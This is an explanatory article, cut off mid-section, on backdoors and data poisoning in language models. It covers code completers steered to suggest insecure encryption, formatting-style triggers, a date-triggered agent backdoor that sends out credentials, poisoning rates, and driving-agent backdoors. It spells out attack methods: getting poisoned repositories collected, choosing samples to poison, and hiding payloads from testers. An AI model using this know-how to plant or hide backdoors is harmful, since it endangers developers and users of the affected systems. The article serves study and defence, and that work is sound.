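# Backdoors and data poisoning in code-generating models and AI agents

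## How a backdoor is planted in a model and how its effect is measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. The harmful output or action that follows is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason to suspect anything. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding or altering some of the data that a model is trained on or looks up. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) trace the first demonstration in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers, in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures to cause misreadings that they had chosen.

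A backdoor can do more damage when the model writes code or operates tools. A person has to act on a backdoored chatbot's harmful output, but the software around a coding agent's model executes what the model writes, often with all the user's permissions. A backdoored agent can therefore wipe a working directory by itself.

### From raw text to an agent that acts

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a sequence of text fragments (tokens) into a prediction of the next one. Developers set these numbers in stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more probable. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) follows a common rule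 of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, more text than anyone proofreads.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller, selected dataset, usually pairs of an input and a desired answer. The model is normally trained to predict only the answer, with the input as context. Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which they can share as a separate file. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the optimiser makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training refers to the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent.

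The simplest way to use the resulting model is as a code assistant. The editor sends the model the code around the cursor, perhaps with comments and other files from the project, and the model continues the code. The programmer reads the suggestion and accepts or rejects it.

An agent removes most of that check. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe the loop for coding agents. A program called a harness (Claude Code and Codex CLI are two) shows the model a context cₖ at step k: the instructions, a description of each available tool, and everything that has happened so far. The model reasons in text and then returns an action aₖ, either a closing message to the user or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a command, open a file or fetch a page. The harness executes the call and receives an observation oₖ. It then appends both to the context:

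cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ)

and the next step begins. The record of observations and actions over one task is a trajectory. Developers often collect trajectories from a strong agent and fine-tune a weaker one on them.

Many agents also have a memory of past tasks or a database of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches texts that resemble the current request and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. What the agent plans, retrieves or observes at one step remains in its input at the next, along with any trigger it contains. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) injected triggers at single points in this loop. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks on tools and 78% of attacks on memory.

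### Trigger map, payload map, poisoning rate

Syros and colleagues specify a backdoor by three things, ⟨τ, π, ρ⟩. The trigger map τ takes an input x and puts the trigger into it. The payload map π takes the proper output y and rewrites it into what the attacker wants. The poisoning rate ρ fixes how many examples get this treatment. From a clean dataset D the attacker picks a subset S with |S| = ρ|D| and builds

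Dₚ = {(τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S}.

The model then trains on D and Dₚ together. The attacker wants the new model f to keep f(x) close to what an unpoisoned model would answer and to satisfy f(τ(x)) = π(y).

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a toy example. Khilar fine-tuned a small open model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, however, a short odd phrase preceded the question and the target answer agreed with the user. After training, the phrase makes the model endorse nearly any wrong suggestion. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as before.

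This works reliably because training lowers the average error over all the examples at once. The clean pairs push the weights towards y, while the poisoned pairs push them towards π(y). If τ changes only one thing, that change separates the two groups, and the rule "answer normally unless the trigger is present" fits both. A large model has ample capacity to learn such an exception. Producing the payload without the trigger raises the error on the clean pairs, which keeps the exception narrow. No clean pair contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data counteracts the exception itself.

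The evidence is mixed on whether later clean training removes a backdoor. Syros and colleagues planted one in Qwen3.5-4B, then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The model produced the payload in 94.8% of triggered trials before this training and 96.2% after it. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on clean text, and the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

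A model learns whichever regularity is easiest to find in its training data, which may not be the attacker's trigger. In the Kerkoporta data, the payload always follows a tool result, so a model could learn to misbehave after any tool result. Syros and colleagues therefore paired each poisoned trajectory with a clean counterfactual that had the same surroundings but no trigger or payload. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how clean data keeps a backdoor from firing without its trigger. Their backdoor makes a tool-using agent send out the user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and benign conversations. Among models that acquired the backdoor, 31 of 36 fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts when poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones,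 compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

Training on the poisoned pairs also teaches the model behavior that the attacker never specified. Pallakonda and colleagues made each poisoned conversation by inserting one extra tool call, an upload, into a benign conversation, so the reply that follows never mentions the upload. At the most predictable decoding setting, none of their poisoned models mentioned it either. The unmodified base model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses.

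### Untriggered poisoning and prompt injection

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats the backdoor as a special type of data poisoning. Poisoning can also make a model behave worse in general, without any trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call one form of this "safety alignment drift", in which a model refuses too little or too much over a broad range of requests after further fine-tuning. Fendley and colleagues fit such cases into the formalism with an identity trigger, a τ that returns the input unchanged. In one study they review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers in the fine-tuning data were enough to give a model a slant that extended beyond the examples it had seen. Testers can find untriggered poisoning in ordinary use if they look for the right symptom, but to find a backdoor they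 also need the trigger or a method that works without it.

In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into something the model will read while it works, such as a web page or an email, and hopes that the model obeys them. This does not alter the model's training, and the effect ends when the text leaves the context. The US standards institute NIST treats prompt injection as a separate class in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), and the OECD's summary of that taxonomy lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the attacks on generative AI. A filter that strips suspicious instructions from incoming text helps against injection, but as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, it cannot remove a backdoor payload in the weights unless the defender knows the trigger.

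Two cases are borderline. In environment poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in web pages or tool outputs so that an agent collecting training data records harmful actions. The attack starts as prompt injection against that agent and creates a backdoor in the agent trained on the data. Poisoned databases are harder to classify. Fendley and colleagues restricted their review to attacks that tamper with training, while Feng and colleagues count poisoned memory as a backdoor. The wider usage makes sense for agents because a poisoned entry lies dormant in the database until a matching request retrieves it, so the system as a whole behaves like a backdoored one even if the model's weights are clean.

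### Three ways to sort the attacks

Surveys classify backdoor attacks differently. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) group them by phase (pretraining, fine-tuning, inference). Li and colleagues group them by the attacker's access, and Feng and colleagues by the part of the agent that the attack compromises. Most of these distinctions fit on three axes: where the poison enters, what the trigger is, and what the payload does. The entry point determines what an attacker needs to control.

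| Where the poison enters | What the attacker does | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Publishes text or code for web crawlers to collect | Public pages or repositories that survive the developer's filters |
| Fine-tuning data | Slips altered pairs or trajectories into a smaller dataset | A dataset the developer downloads, a contractor's contribution, or an upload to a fine-tuning service |
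| Published weights | Trains the backdoor in, then releases the model or adapter | The whole training run, plus a reason for people to download the result |
| In-context examples | Alters the worked examples in the input, from which the model picks up a task without any change to its weights | The prompt or the template behind it |
| Memory or database | Writes entries that retrieval will later fetch | Write access to the store, and some idea of what retrieval selects |

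The attack in the first row doesn't require access to the developer's machines. For code, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists ways to get poisoned material into the training data: publish repositories, send pull requests to popular projects, post snippets on developer forums, and inflate stars and forks so that the material looks worth collecting. But the attacker has no control over the training that follows. An attacker who publishes weights has full control of the model until its release and none afterwards. In Syros and colleagues' attack, the attacker cannot choose the victim or the harness the victim runs, so the backdoor has to work in settings the attacker never saw.

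Something must also deliver the trigger, and here the second axis matters. In rough order of how hard they are to spot, triggers may be:

- a word or short phrase, often a rare one so that users don't type it by accident;
- a style, such as an unusual sentence structure, a coding habit, or (an example from Zhou and colleagues) an exam question in mock-Elizabethan English;
- a scenario, meaning a situation such as a certain combination of objects on the road, with no fixed wording;
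- a retrieved text, which reaches the model only when the database returns it;
- an ordinary string that turns up in normal work, such as a file path or a date.

A rare-word trigger has to be put in the model's input by the attacker or a planted file. SilentCall's trigger depends on the date, so nobody has to insert it. Researchers who study code models also classify triggers by form. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi distinguished fixed triggers, which are the same snippet every time, from grammatical triggers, which a small set of rules generates in many variants. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adds adaptive triggers, which vary with the surrounding code, making them stealthier.

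Payloads come in fewer kinds. The model may write insecure code that a programmer accepts. It may take a harmful action, such as running a destructive command or suddenly stopping a vehicle. Or it may change an intermediate step, such as the choice of tool or one line of a plan, and still deliver a final answer that looks right. Syros and colleagues also distinguish payloads by their effect on the user's task. A truncating payload destroys files that the task depends on, so the work stops and the victim notices, while an interleaving payload runs alongside the task and lets it finish normally.

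### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a code assistant on 1,000 pairs, and an attacker has altered 20 of them. The poisoning rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Testers who know the trigger then run 200 prompts that contain it, and the payload appears in 190 responses. The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. They run another 200 prompts without the trigger, and the payload appears in 4 responses, or 2%. This figure matches the poisoning rate only by coincidence, because it describes the finished model, while the poisoning rate describes the training data.

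A payload that appears in 4 of 200 tests without the trigger may not be a leak in the backdoor, because a clean model might write it just as often if it is a common kind of insecure code. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares the untriggered rate with a clean model's for every backdoor it plants, and in most cases the two are close. The exceptions are backdoors meant to stop 8- and 12-billion-parameter models from refusing harmful requests, where the payload appeared without the trigger in 23 to 45% of tests. A sample of 200 is also small, and 4 payloads in 200 tests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%.

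Even a true untriggered rate of 2% would make the backdoor hard to hide. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, then over 10,000 requests the model produces the payload about once because of the trigger and about 200 times without it, and somebody will investigate. Attack papers therefore report the untriggered rate beside the success rate.

The example lacks two measurements. Clean performance measures how well the assistant does its ordinary job when no trigger is present, for example the share of programming problems it solves. The false alarm rate is how often the payload appears in near-miss situations, which resemble the trigger but don't match it exactly. A backdoor that never activates on 200 random prompts can still activate on a one-letter variant of its trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues test for this and report the complement, near-trigger accuracy, which stayed high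 in their experiments. The names are not standardised. SilentCall's "false positive rate" and Kerkoporta's "false-trigger rate" both refer to inputs without any trigger, while detection papers use "false positive rate" for clean items that a detector wrongly flags.

The 95% figure also depends on the tests and on what counts as success. For one payload in Qwen3.5-4B, Syros and colleagues measured a 92.2% success rate on held-out tasks of the kind used in training. On real open-source repositories, the model produced the malicious call in 41.3% of trials, and the call achieved its purpose in 32.7%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports success within 32 attempts separately from success on a single attempt.

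### Why the poisoning rate misleads

Papers calculate the poisoning rate differently. Fendley and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set. Syros and colleagues divide it by the size of the clean corpus, then add clean counterfactuals to the training data. Under their formula, a rate of 50% means 50 poisoned trajectories and 50 counterfactuals for every 100 clean trajectories, so poison makes up a quarter of the final mixture.

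The number of poisoned documents predicts whether a backdoor works better than their share of the training data does. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave each the same number of poisoned documents, meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold while the effect held steady. The same group also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the outcome, so adding clean data gives a developer little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

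The figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor. Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In the SilentCall runs, no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned conversations, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. By that standard, the 20 pairs in the worked example would not have installed a backdoor, though a simpler payload might need far fewer examples. Chance also matters near the threshold, where four runs on identical data ended with almost the same training loss but success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Results vary by model too. One misclassification backdoor in ToxScreen had a success rate at or near 100% in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2 to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B.

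When Syros and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 25% to 50%, average attack success on unfamiliar repositories rose from 33–63% to 84–95%. But they kept the clean corpus the same, so the number of poisoned trajectories doubled too, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the rate or the number caused the increase. Separating the two requires varying the poisoned and benign examples independently, as SilentCall does.

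*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most studies poison 5% of the training data or less because they assume an outside attacker who must avoid the model builder's notice. A malicious model builder can poison half the data or all of it, so a defence tested only at 5% or less remains untested against that kind of attack.

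## Code assistants trained to suggest insecure code

When a code assistant completes a line, it often makes a security decision for the programmer, such as which encryption mode to use or whether to check what a visitor typed into a form. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) was the first paper to show that an attacker could steer these decisions by poisoning a completion model. The models in the study are tiny by present standards, but an attack from 2026 uses the same main idea, a trigger that the victim types without any help from the attacker.

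### Poisoned files in public repositories

The team attacked two Python code completers: a GPT-2 model with over 100 million parameters and their own version of Pythia, a smaller network that Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor (unrelated to the Pythia models in Souly and colleagues' experiments). Both completers learned from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories.

The attacker in this scenario wants the code completer to recommend one of three insecure options. The first is ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption. The second is SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an eavesdropper steal credentials. The third is a low iteration count for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password faster to guess.

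To make a code completer prefer ECB, the attacker takes ordinary code files, adds a line selecting ECB where a programmer would choose an encryption mode, and publishes the files where the completer's developer will collect them. Training on them makes the completer more likely to suggest ECB after similar code. The trigger is the point where a programmer chooses a mode, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's editor. The files must be syntactically valid, or a simple filter would find them, but they don't have to work because nobody runs them. Getting them collected was not hard. In 2020, about 600 stars put a repository among GitHub's 5,000 most popular Python projects, and several websites sold stars.

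Schuster and colleagues also aimed the attack at single projects. Files in a project tend to share text near the top, such as an author's name or an import of the project's own module. The attacker builds one set of poisoned files that contain this text and use the insecure option, and another set that lack the text and use a secure option. The model learns to recommend the insecure ECB encryption mode only inside the target project. The attack could also target a company or an individual developer whose files share identifying text.

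The researchers tested attackers who could only add files to the training corpus and attackers who could fine-tune the finished completer directly. The table gives the share of test locations where the GPT-2 completer's top suggestion was the insecure option.

| GPT-2 completer | ECB | SSLv3 | Low iteration count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned files, aimed at everyone | 100.0% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
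| Poisoned files, aimed at one project: inside it | 49.5% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Poisoned files, aimed at one project: elsewhere | 22.0% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| Direct fine-tuning, aimed at one project: inside it | 73.6% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Direct fine-tuning, aimed at one project: elsewhere | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Poisoned files alone worked very well when the attack targeted everyone, but the effect was hard to limit to one project. Roughly a quarter of the suggestions outside the target project were also insecure, even though the attacker had used 6,000 files instead of the usual 800 to 2,400. Direct fine-tuning was much more precise. In three case studies on real projects, it raised the model's confidence in the insecure option to between 98% and 100%. Outside the targeted projects, it made the completer safer than the clean model, and average confidence in the insecure ECB mode fell from 7.7%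 to 0.3%. Someone testing the model on random projects would have concluded that its security had improved.

The results for Pythia were less consistent. Poisoned files aimed at one project made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 96.7% of cases inside the project and 11.7% outside it, but they never made ECB the top suggestion. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the poisoning in either model. The data-poisoned GPT-2 models included the correct completion in their top five suggestions 92.6 to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

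Later work made these attacks harder to detect. TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani et al., 2024) showed that the poisoned files need not contain the whole payload, and CodeBreaker (Yan et al., 2024) showed that code scanners can miss the flaws a poisoned model generates.

### A programmer's formatting as the trigger

A trigger word is hard to get into a code completer's input, because that input is mostly the programmer's own unfinished code. The attack in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses the code's layout as the trigger instead.

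Python programmers often run a formatter, a program that adjusts indentation, spacing and line breaks to fit a set style without changing what the code does. Tran and colleagues studied five common styles: Black, PEP 8, Yapf, and the house styles of Google and Facebook. They reviewed the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluded those that contained no code or took no contributions, and found that 68% of the rest required contributors to follow a style. Programmers on these projects therefore apply the trigger, a formatting style, to every file, usually automatically.

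Formatting has other advantages for an attacker. It runs through the whole file, so the model can pick it up in many places. The characters differ between files, so a defender has no fixed string to search for. Because the code behaves exactly as before, tests still pass and reviewers have nothing to object to. An attacker can also choose a style to suit a particular victim, whose formatting habits are often visible in public repositories.

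The attack requires full control over training. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, and advertises it as a secure assistant that respects the user's coding style. The paper does not show that an attacker could plant this backdoor by slipping files into another company's training data, as Schuster and colleagues did.

### Teaching a model to notice formatting

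Tran and colleagues first found that existing models couldn't do what the attack requires. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the main model in the study, largely ignored the style of its input when it wrote new code, and it rarely produced vulnerable code. The researchers therefore assembled two datasets.

The first contains about 100,000 real Python files, divided among the five styles. Each file has one function removed for the model to fill in. The second contains 119,125 short programs that a language model wrote for 220 uses in fields such as healthcare and finance. The researchers used CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaw, to sort these programs into vulnerable and secure. They then made contrasting pairs, in which formatted code leads to a vulnerable function and unformatted code to a secure one. These pairs serve the same purpose as Syros and colleagues' clean counterfactuals.

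Training then has two steps. The model first learns from the real files to recognise and follow a style, then learns from the contrasting pairs, half of them poisoned, to write vulnerable code in the trigger style. When the researchers mixed the two datasets and trained a smaller model on everything at once, no backdoor formed, and the model wrote vulnerable code as rarely as before. They attribute this to the small share of poisoned examples in the mixture. Leaving out the first step weakened the backdoor but did not prevent it. Success on real code fell from 90.9% to 87.7% for one weakness and from 35.3% to 21.1% for another, and for all five weaknesses the model wrote more vulnerable code when the trigger was absent.

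The model also learns to write a sentence before its code, stating whether the input follows the trigger style. The programmer doesn't see this sentence, because the editor shows only the code. The sentence would help a defender who logged the model's raw output, because code assistants don't normally comment on formatting before every suggestion.

### Vulnerability rates with and without the trigger

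The experiments cover five weaknesses from a standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Improper input validation (CWE-20) means that a program uses data it should have checked first. Path traversal (CWE-22) lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. The other three let a user inject operating-system commands (CWE-78), scripts that run in another visitor's browser (CWE-79, cross-site scripting) or database queries (CWE-89, SQL injection).

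The researchers trained a separate backdoored Qwen model for each weakness, with Yapf as the trigger. They then had each model complete real programs that CodeQL had found secure and that involved the kind of operation relevant to that model's weakness. They checked each completed program with CodeQL.

| Weakness | Test programs | Clean model, formatted code | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Poisoned model, formatted code |
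|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 618 | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 441 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 64.8% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 220 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 251 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 95.2% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 170 | 4.2% | 1.1% | 35.3% |

The input-validation result, 90.9% against 5.8%, is among the best of the five. SQL injection did much worse. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's safety training but report no test of that explanation. Cross-site scripting had the highest success rate, but its backdoor also leaked the most. On unformatted code, the poisoned model produced the flaw in 9.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the clean model.

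On 1,000 randomly chosen programs, the attack's success rate with the trigger ranged from 1.0% for SQL injection to 83.2% for cross-site scripting. The SQL injection rate is probably low because few random programs query a database. The cross-site scripting rate is more surprising, since most random programs presumably don't build web pages. The model must often have added web code that the task didn't call for, and a programmer who read the suggestion would have had a fair chance of noticing.

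Unformatted code is also an easy comparison, because many programmers use formatters other than Yapf and their code looks more like the trigger. The main results don't include a false alarm rate for that code. The backdoor does tolerate some variation in formatting. In a smaller model, changing up to five of Yapf's settings lowered success only gradually, with the rate for input validation falling at first from about 97% to about 91%.

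Yapf was the best trigger because it looks least like the other styles. With Google's style as the trigger and a test set of generated programs, a model poisoned for command injection produced the flaw in 84.1% of formatted cases and 54.3% of unformatted ones, so users would often see the flaw even without the trigger. The attack therefore works best on Yapf users, but Tran and colleagues don't say how many there are. Their figure of more than 4.7 million editor users covers the Black and Yapf plugins together.

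The method also worked on three other open models, which the researchers likewise tested on generated programs. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct produced the target flaw in 71.7 to 95.4% of triggered cases, depending on the flaw, and CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat in 72.4 to 97.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was the most resistant, at 27.5 to 82.5%.

The backdoor makes the model worse at ordinary programming. Tran and colleagues put the loss below 5% in their abstract, but their own measurements include larger drops. The clean Qwen model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On a second test, MBPP, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. Since the original model is public, a careful downloader could compare the two and ask why a supposedly improved version was worse at programming.

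Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, caught about 74% of the command injections that the poisoned CodeQwen model wrote but none of the flaws in three other classes. CodeQL caught every flaw in the table, because a completion counted as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it. A developer who ran the same CodeQL checks on each accepted suggestion would have caught them all. The success rates are also harder to interpret because CodeQL selected the examples the model learned from. The model may have become good at producing code that CodeQL flags, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

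An editor plugin could also remove the trigger by converting the code to another layout before sending it to the model. The researchers tried altered Yapf settings but not this stronger version. It should work unless the attacker chose the new layout as the trigger or the backdoor also fires on that layout. The second possibility is another reason the missing false alarm rate matters.

### Background and triggered vulnerability

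Code models write insecure code even without an attacker because they learn from repositories that contain plenty of it. In two of Schuster and colleagues' three case studies, the target project was already misusing cryptography before the attack. Their clean GPT-2 completer listed ECB, an insecure encryption mode, among its top five suggestions at every test location. These findings raise the question of whether a backdoor adds much to the existing problem.

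The effect of a poisoning attack is the difference between two rates measured on the same prompts. Background vulnerability is how often a clean model writes the flaw, and triggered vulnerability is the poisoned model's attack success rate. For input validation, Tran and colleagues' clean model wrote flawed completions for about 21 of the 618 formatted programs, compared with about 562 for the poisoned model. The difference for SQL injection is smaller, at 31 percentage points, but still well above the background rate of 4.2%.

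The background rate depends heavily on the prompts. On generated programs, which the researchers built around risky operations, the clean Qwen model produced path traversal flaws in 29.3% of unformatted cases. The poisoned model produced them in 12.8%, because its training had included many secure answers to unformatted prompts. It would therefore have looked safer than the clean model in a comparison on such prompts.

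Ordinary bad code also has a weaker effect on a model than deliberately poisoned code. Tran and colleagues searched six million public programs for real vulnerabilities and fine-tuned a model on the ones they found. Flawed input validation rose from 3.4% to 38.2% of completions, path traversal from 3.5% to 14.2%, and cross-site scripting only from 0.5% to 2.3%. They found too few examples of command injection to train on. Natural flaws are scattered over thousands of unrelated tasks, and nothing in the surrounding code reliably predicts them, so the model has no consistent rule to learn.

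A triggered flaw is also more useful to an attacker, who knows in advance which projects to examine for it. The objection does hold for single cases, because a programmer can't tell from one insecure suggestion whether a backdoor caused it. Neither Schuster's team nor Tran's measured how often programmers accept the insecure suggestions, and the harm depends on that rate whether or not there is a backdoor.

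### What makes a backdoor easier to plant

Tran's team used thousands of poisoned examples because they controlled the whole training set. An outside attacker has to use far fewer. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions under which a handful is enough to plant a backdoor.

One study examined models that summarise code rather than write it. The payload was a fixed, harmless-sounding sentence that replaced the true description, so a reviewer who relied on the summary might approve dangerous code. Each trigger was a single inserted line that had no effect on the program. The researchers fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on Java functions and their descriptions. All three are much smaller than current assistants.

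In a training set of 10,000 samples, a single poisoned sample had no effect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger, the attack success rate rose from zero to over 80% somewhere between 3 and 9 poisoned samples. Without the trigger, models produced the false summary in fewer than 0.1% of cases at these low poisoning rates, and their ordinary summaries stayed about as good as before.

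The team then fixed the number of poisoned samples at 20 and varied the amount of clean data. They chose 20 because half the repositories in the dataset contribute at least that many functions, so one compromised repository could supply them all. The simplest trigger worked on CodeT5 in 82.9% of tests with a dataset of 300,000, but in only 2.2% with the full set of 454,451. Wang and colleagues highlight the full dataset in their abstract and report that 20 samples successfully implant backdoors. This is true only in a weak sense, because the best result for any trigger at that size was 14.1%. PLBART never acquired the backdoor from 20 samples, even in a dataset of 100,000.

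This seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that extra clean data hardly mattered, most likely because 20 samples are very close to the minimum for this task, where small changes have large effects. The uneven results fit this explanation. A more varied trigger worked on CodeT5 in about 10% of tests with 250,000 samples and in 51.8% with 300,000. More clean data may therefore defeat an attack that barely works, but a developer can't know how close to the minimum an attacker is.

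**Batch size.** With 10 poisoned samples in 10,000, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1, where the model adjusts its weights after every sample, to under 5% at a batch size of 32. A poisoned sample determines the whole adjustment in a batch of one, but clean samples dilute its effect in a larger batch. Wang and colleagues suggest larger batches as a precaution. However, the number of passes through the data stayed the same, so larger batches also meant fewer adjustments and less training. All three models summarised less well at batch size 32, and PLBART's quality score fell from about 18 to 2.7. Some of the protection may therefore have come from the models learning less in general.

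With only five poisoned samples, CodeT5 and PLBART showed almost no backdoor during the first three epochs (passes through the training data) but acquired one later. Longer training could also weaken a backdoor. In CodeT5+, the attack's success rate with the simplest trigger fell from over 90% after four epochs to about 25% after ten. The researchers think the model began to memorise the five samples as a whole and stopped treating the trigger as a separate signal. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the success rate exceeded 99% after one epoch.

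**Trigger length and wording.** Longer triggers worked better. With 5 poisoned samples, the average success rate on CodeT5+ was 2.4% when the researchers lengthened the trigger by one to five words and 29.6% when they added six to ten. Triggers with rare words also tended to do better, although the correlation was modest and not statistically significant for CodeT5+. The stealthiest trigger, a comment that a language model wrote to suit each function, was the hardest for models to learn and the most likely to activate by accident. An attacker who wants to avoid detection therefore needs more poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues' formatting trigger is an extreme case that used thousands of them.

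The user's settings also matter a little. A model set to pick its words more randomly is less likely to produce the attacker's exact sentence. For some triggers in CodeT5, this nearly halved the attack's success rate, but the effect disappeared once 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

These findings may not transfer fully to insecure code. A fixed sentence is easy for a model to learn because the words are the same whatever the input, but a vulnerable function has to fit the program around it. Tran and colleagues' experience suggests that teaching a model to write such functions takes far more examples.

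### Choosing which samples to poison

All the attacks so far place the trigger in more or less randomly chosen files. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, from October 2026, tests whether choosing the files better lets an attacker poison fewer of them. The attacker trains their own model on similar data and measures, for each candidate file, how much the trigger itself changes that model's support for the desired output. The attacker keeps the candidates with the largest change, because a program that pushes the model towards that output for some unrelated reason teaches it little about the trigger.

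Only one of the three tasks in the study involves writing code. The attacked model, built on CodeBERT (2020), repairs faulty Java functions, and the payload is a fixed "repair" that contains an infinite loop. Poisoning 140 randomly chosen samples, or 0.30% of the 46,680 in the training set, already succeeded in 87 to 98% of tests, depending on the trigger. With 93 poisoned samples (0.20%), the attack succeeded in 48 to 73% of tests when the samples were chosen at random and 61 to 88% when they were chosen by the study's selection method. Selection thus helps most when the attacker can poison barely enough samples for the attack to work. For one of the five triggers, the advantage was under 5 points, with standard deviations of around 30 over a few runs, so it may be chance.

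The lowest poisoning rate that worked was 0.07%, or 56 of 80,000 samples, in a task where the model judges whether two functions do the same thing. Poisoning selected samples achieved 77% success there and poisoning random ones 23%, compared with 8% for a clean model. In a third task, spotting defective code, poisoning only 21 selected samples raised success to between 61% and 93%. A clean model gave the attacker's answer in 51 to 63% of the same tests because it often overlooks defects, so the poison added between 3 and 29 points.

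The success of random choice also varied widely between runs. At the lowest rate in the repair task, the standard deviation was 24 to 36 points, because some draws happened to contain useful samples and others didn't. An average of about 50% can therefore include runs in which the backdoor worked almost every time, and an attacker who knows nothing about selection may still get lucky.

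## Trigger words, staged scenarios and poisoned knowledge in driving and household agents

Language models can also plan actions for embodied agents, such as cars and household robots, where a wrong decision can injure someone. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of triggering a backdoor in such agents. They tested the attacks, together called BALD, on GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-7B and PaLM2, which newer models have since replaced.

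The language model in these agents works only with text. Other software turns the sensor readings into a written description of the scene, and the model reasons about it in writing before choosing an action from a short list, such as accelerating or changing lanes. General-purpose models of that time were poor at this. GPT-3.5 made the right decision in 48% of street scenes before fine-tuning and in 72% after fine-tuning on clean driving examples. Operators therefore have a good reason to download a fine-tuned model, which can contain a backdoor.

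### The attacker's objectives and access

The attacker in BALD fine-tunes a model and publishes it as an improvement, as does the attacker behind the formatting backdoor in code assistants. The poisoning rate can therefore be high, as long as the model does its normal work about as well as an honestly fine-tuned one and doesn't produce the payload unexpectedly.

Jiao and colleagues write the attacker's objectives as three quantities to minimise. Let M₀ be a benign model, M′ the backdoored one, d the worked examples in the prompt, q the description of the current scene and t the trigger. The loss ℒ measures how much two answers differ, and E is the average over many scenes.

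- The trigger should produce the attacker's chosen response: minimise E[ℒ(M′(d, q, t), r_attack)].
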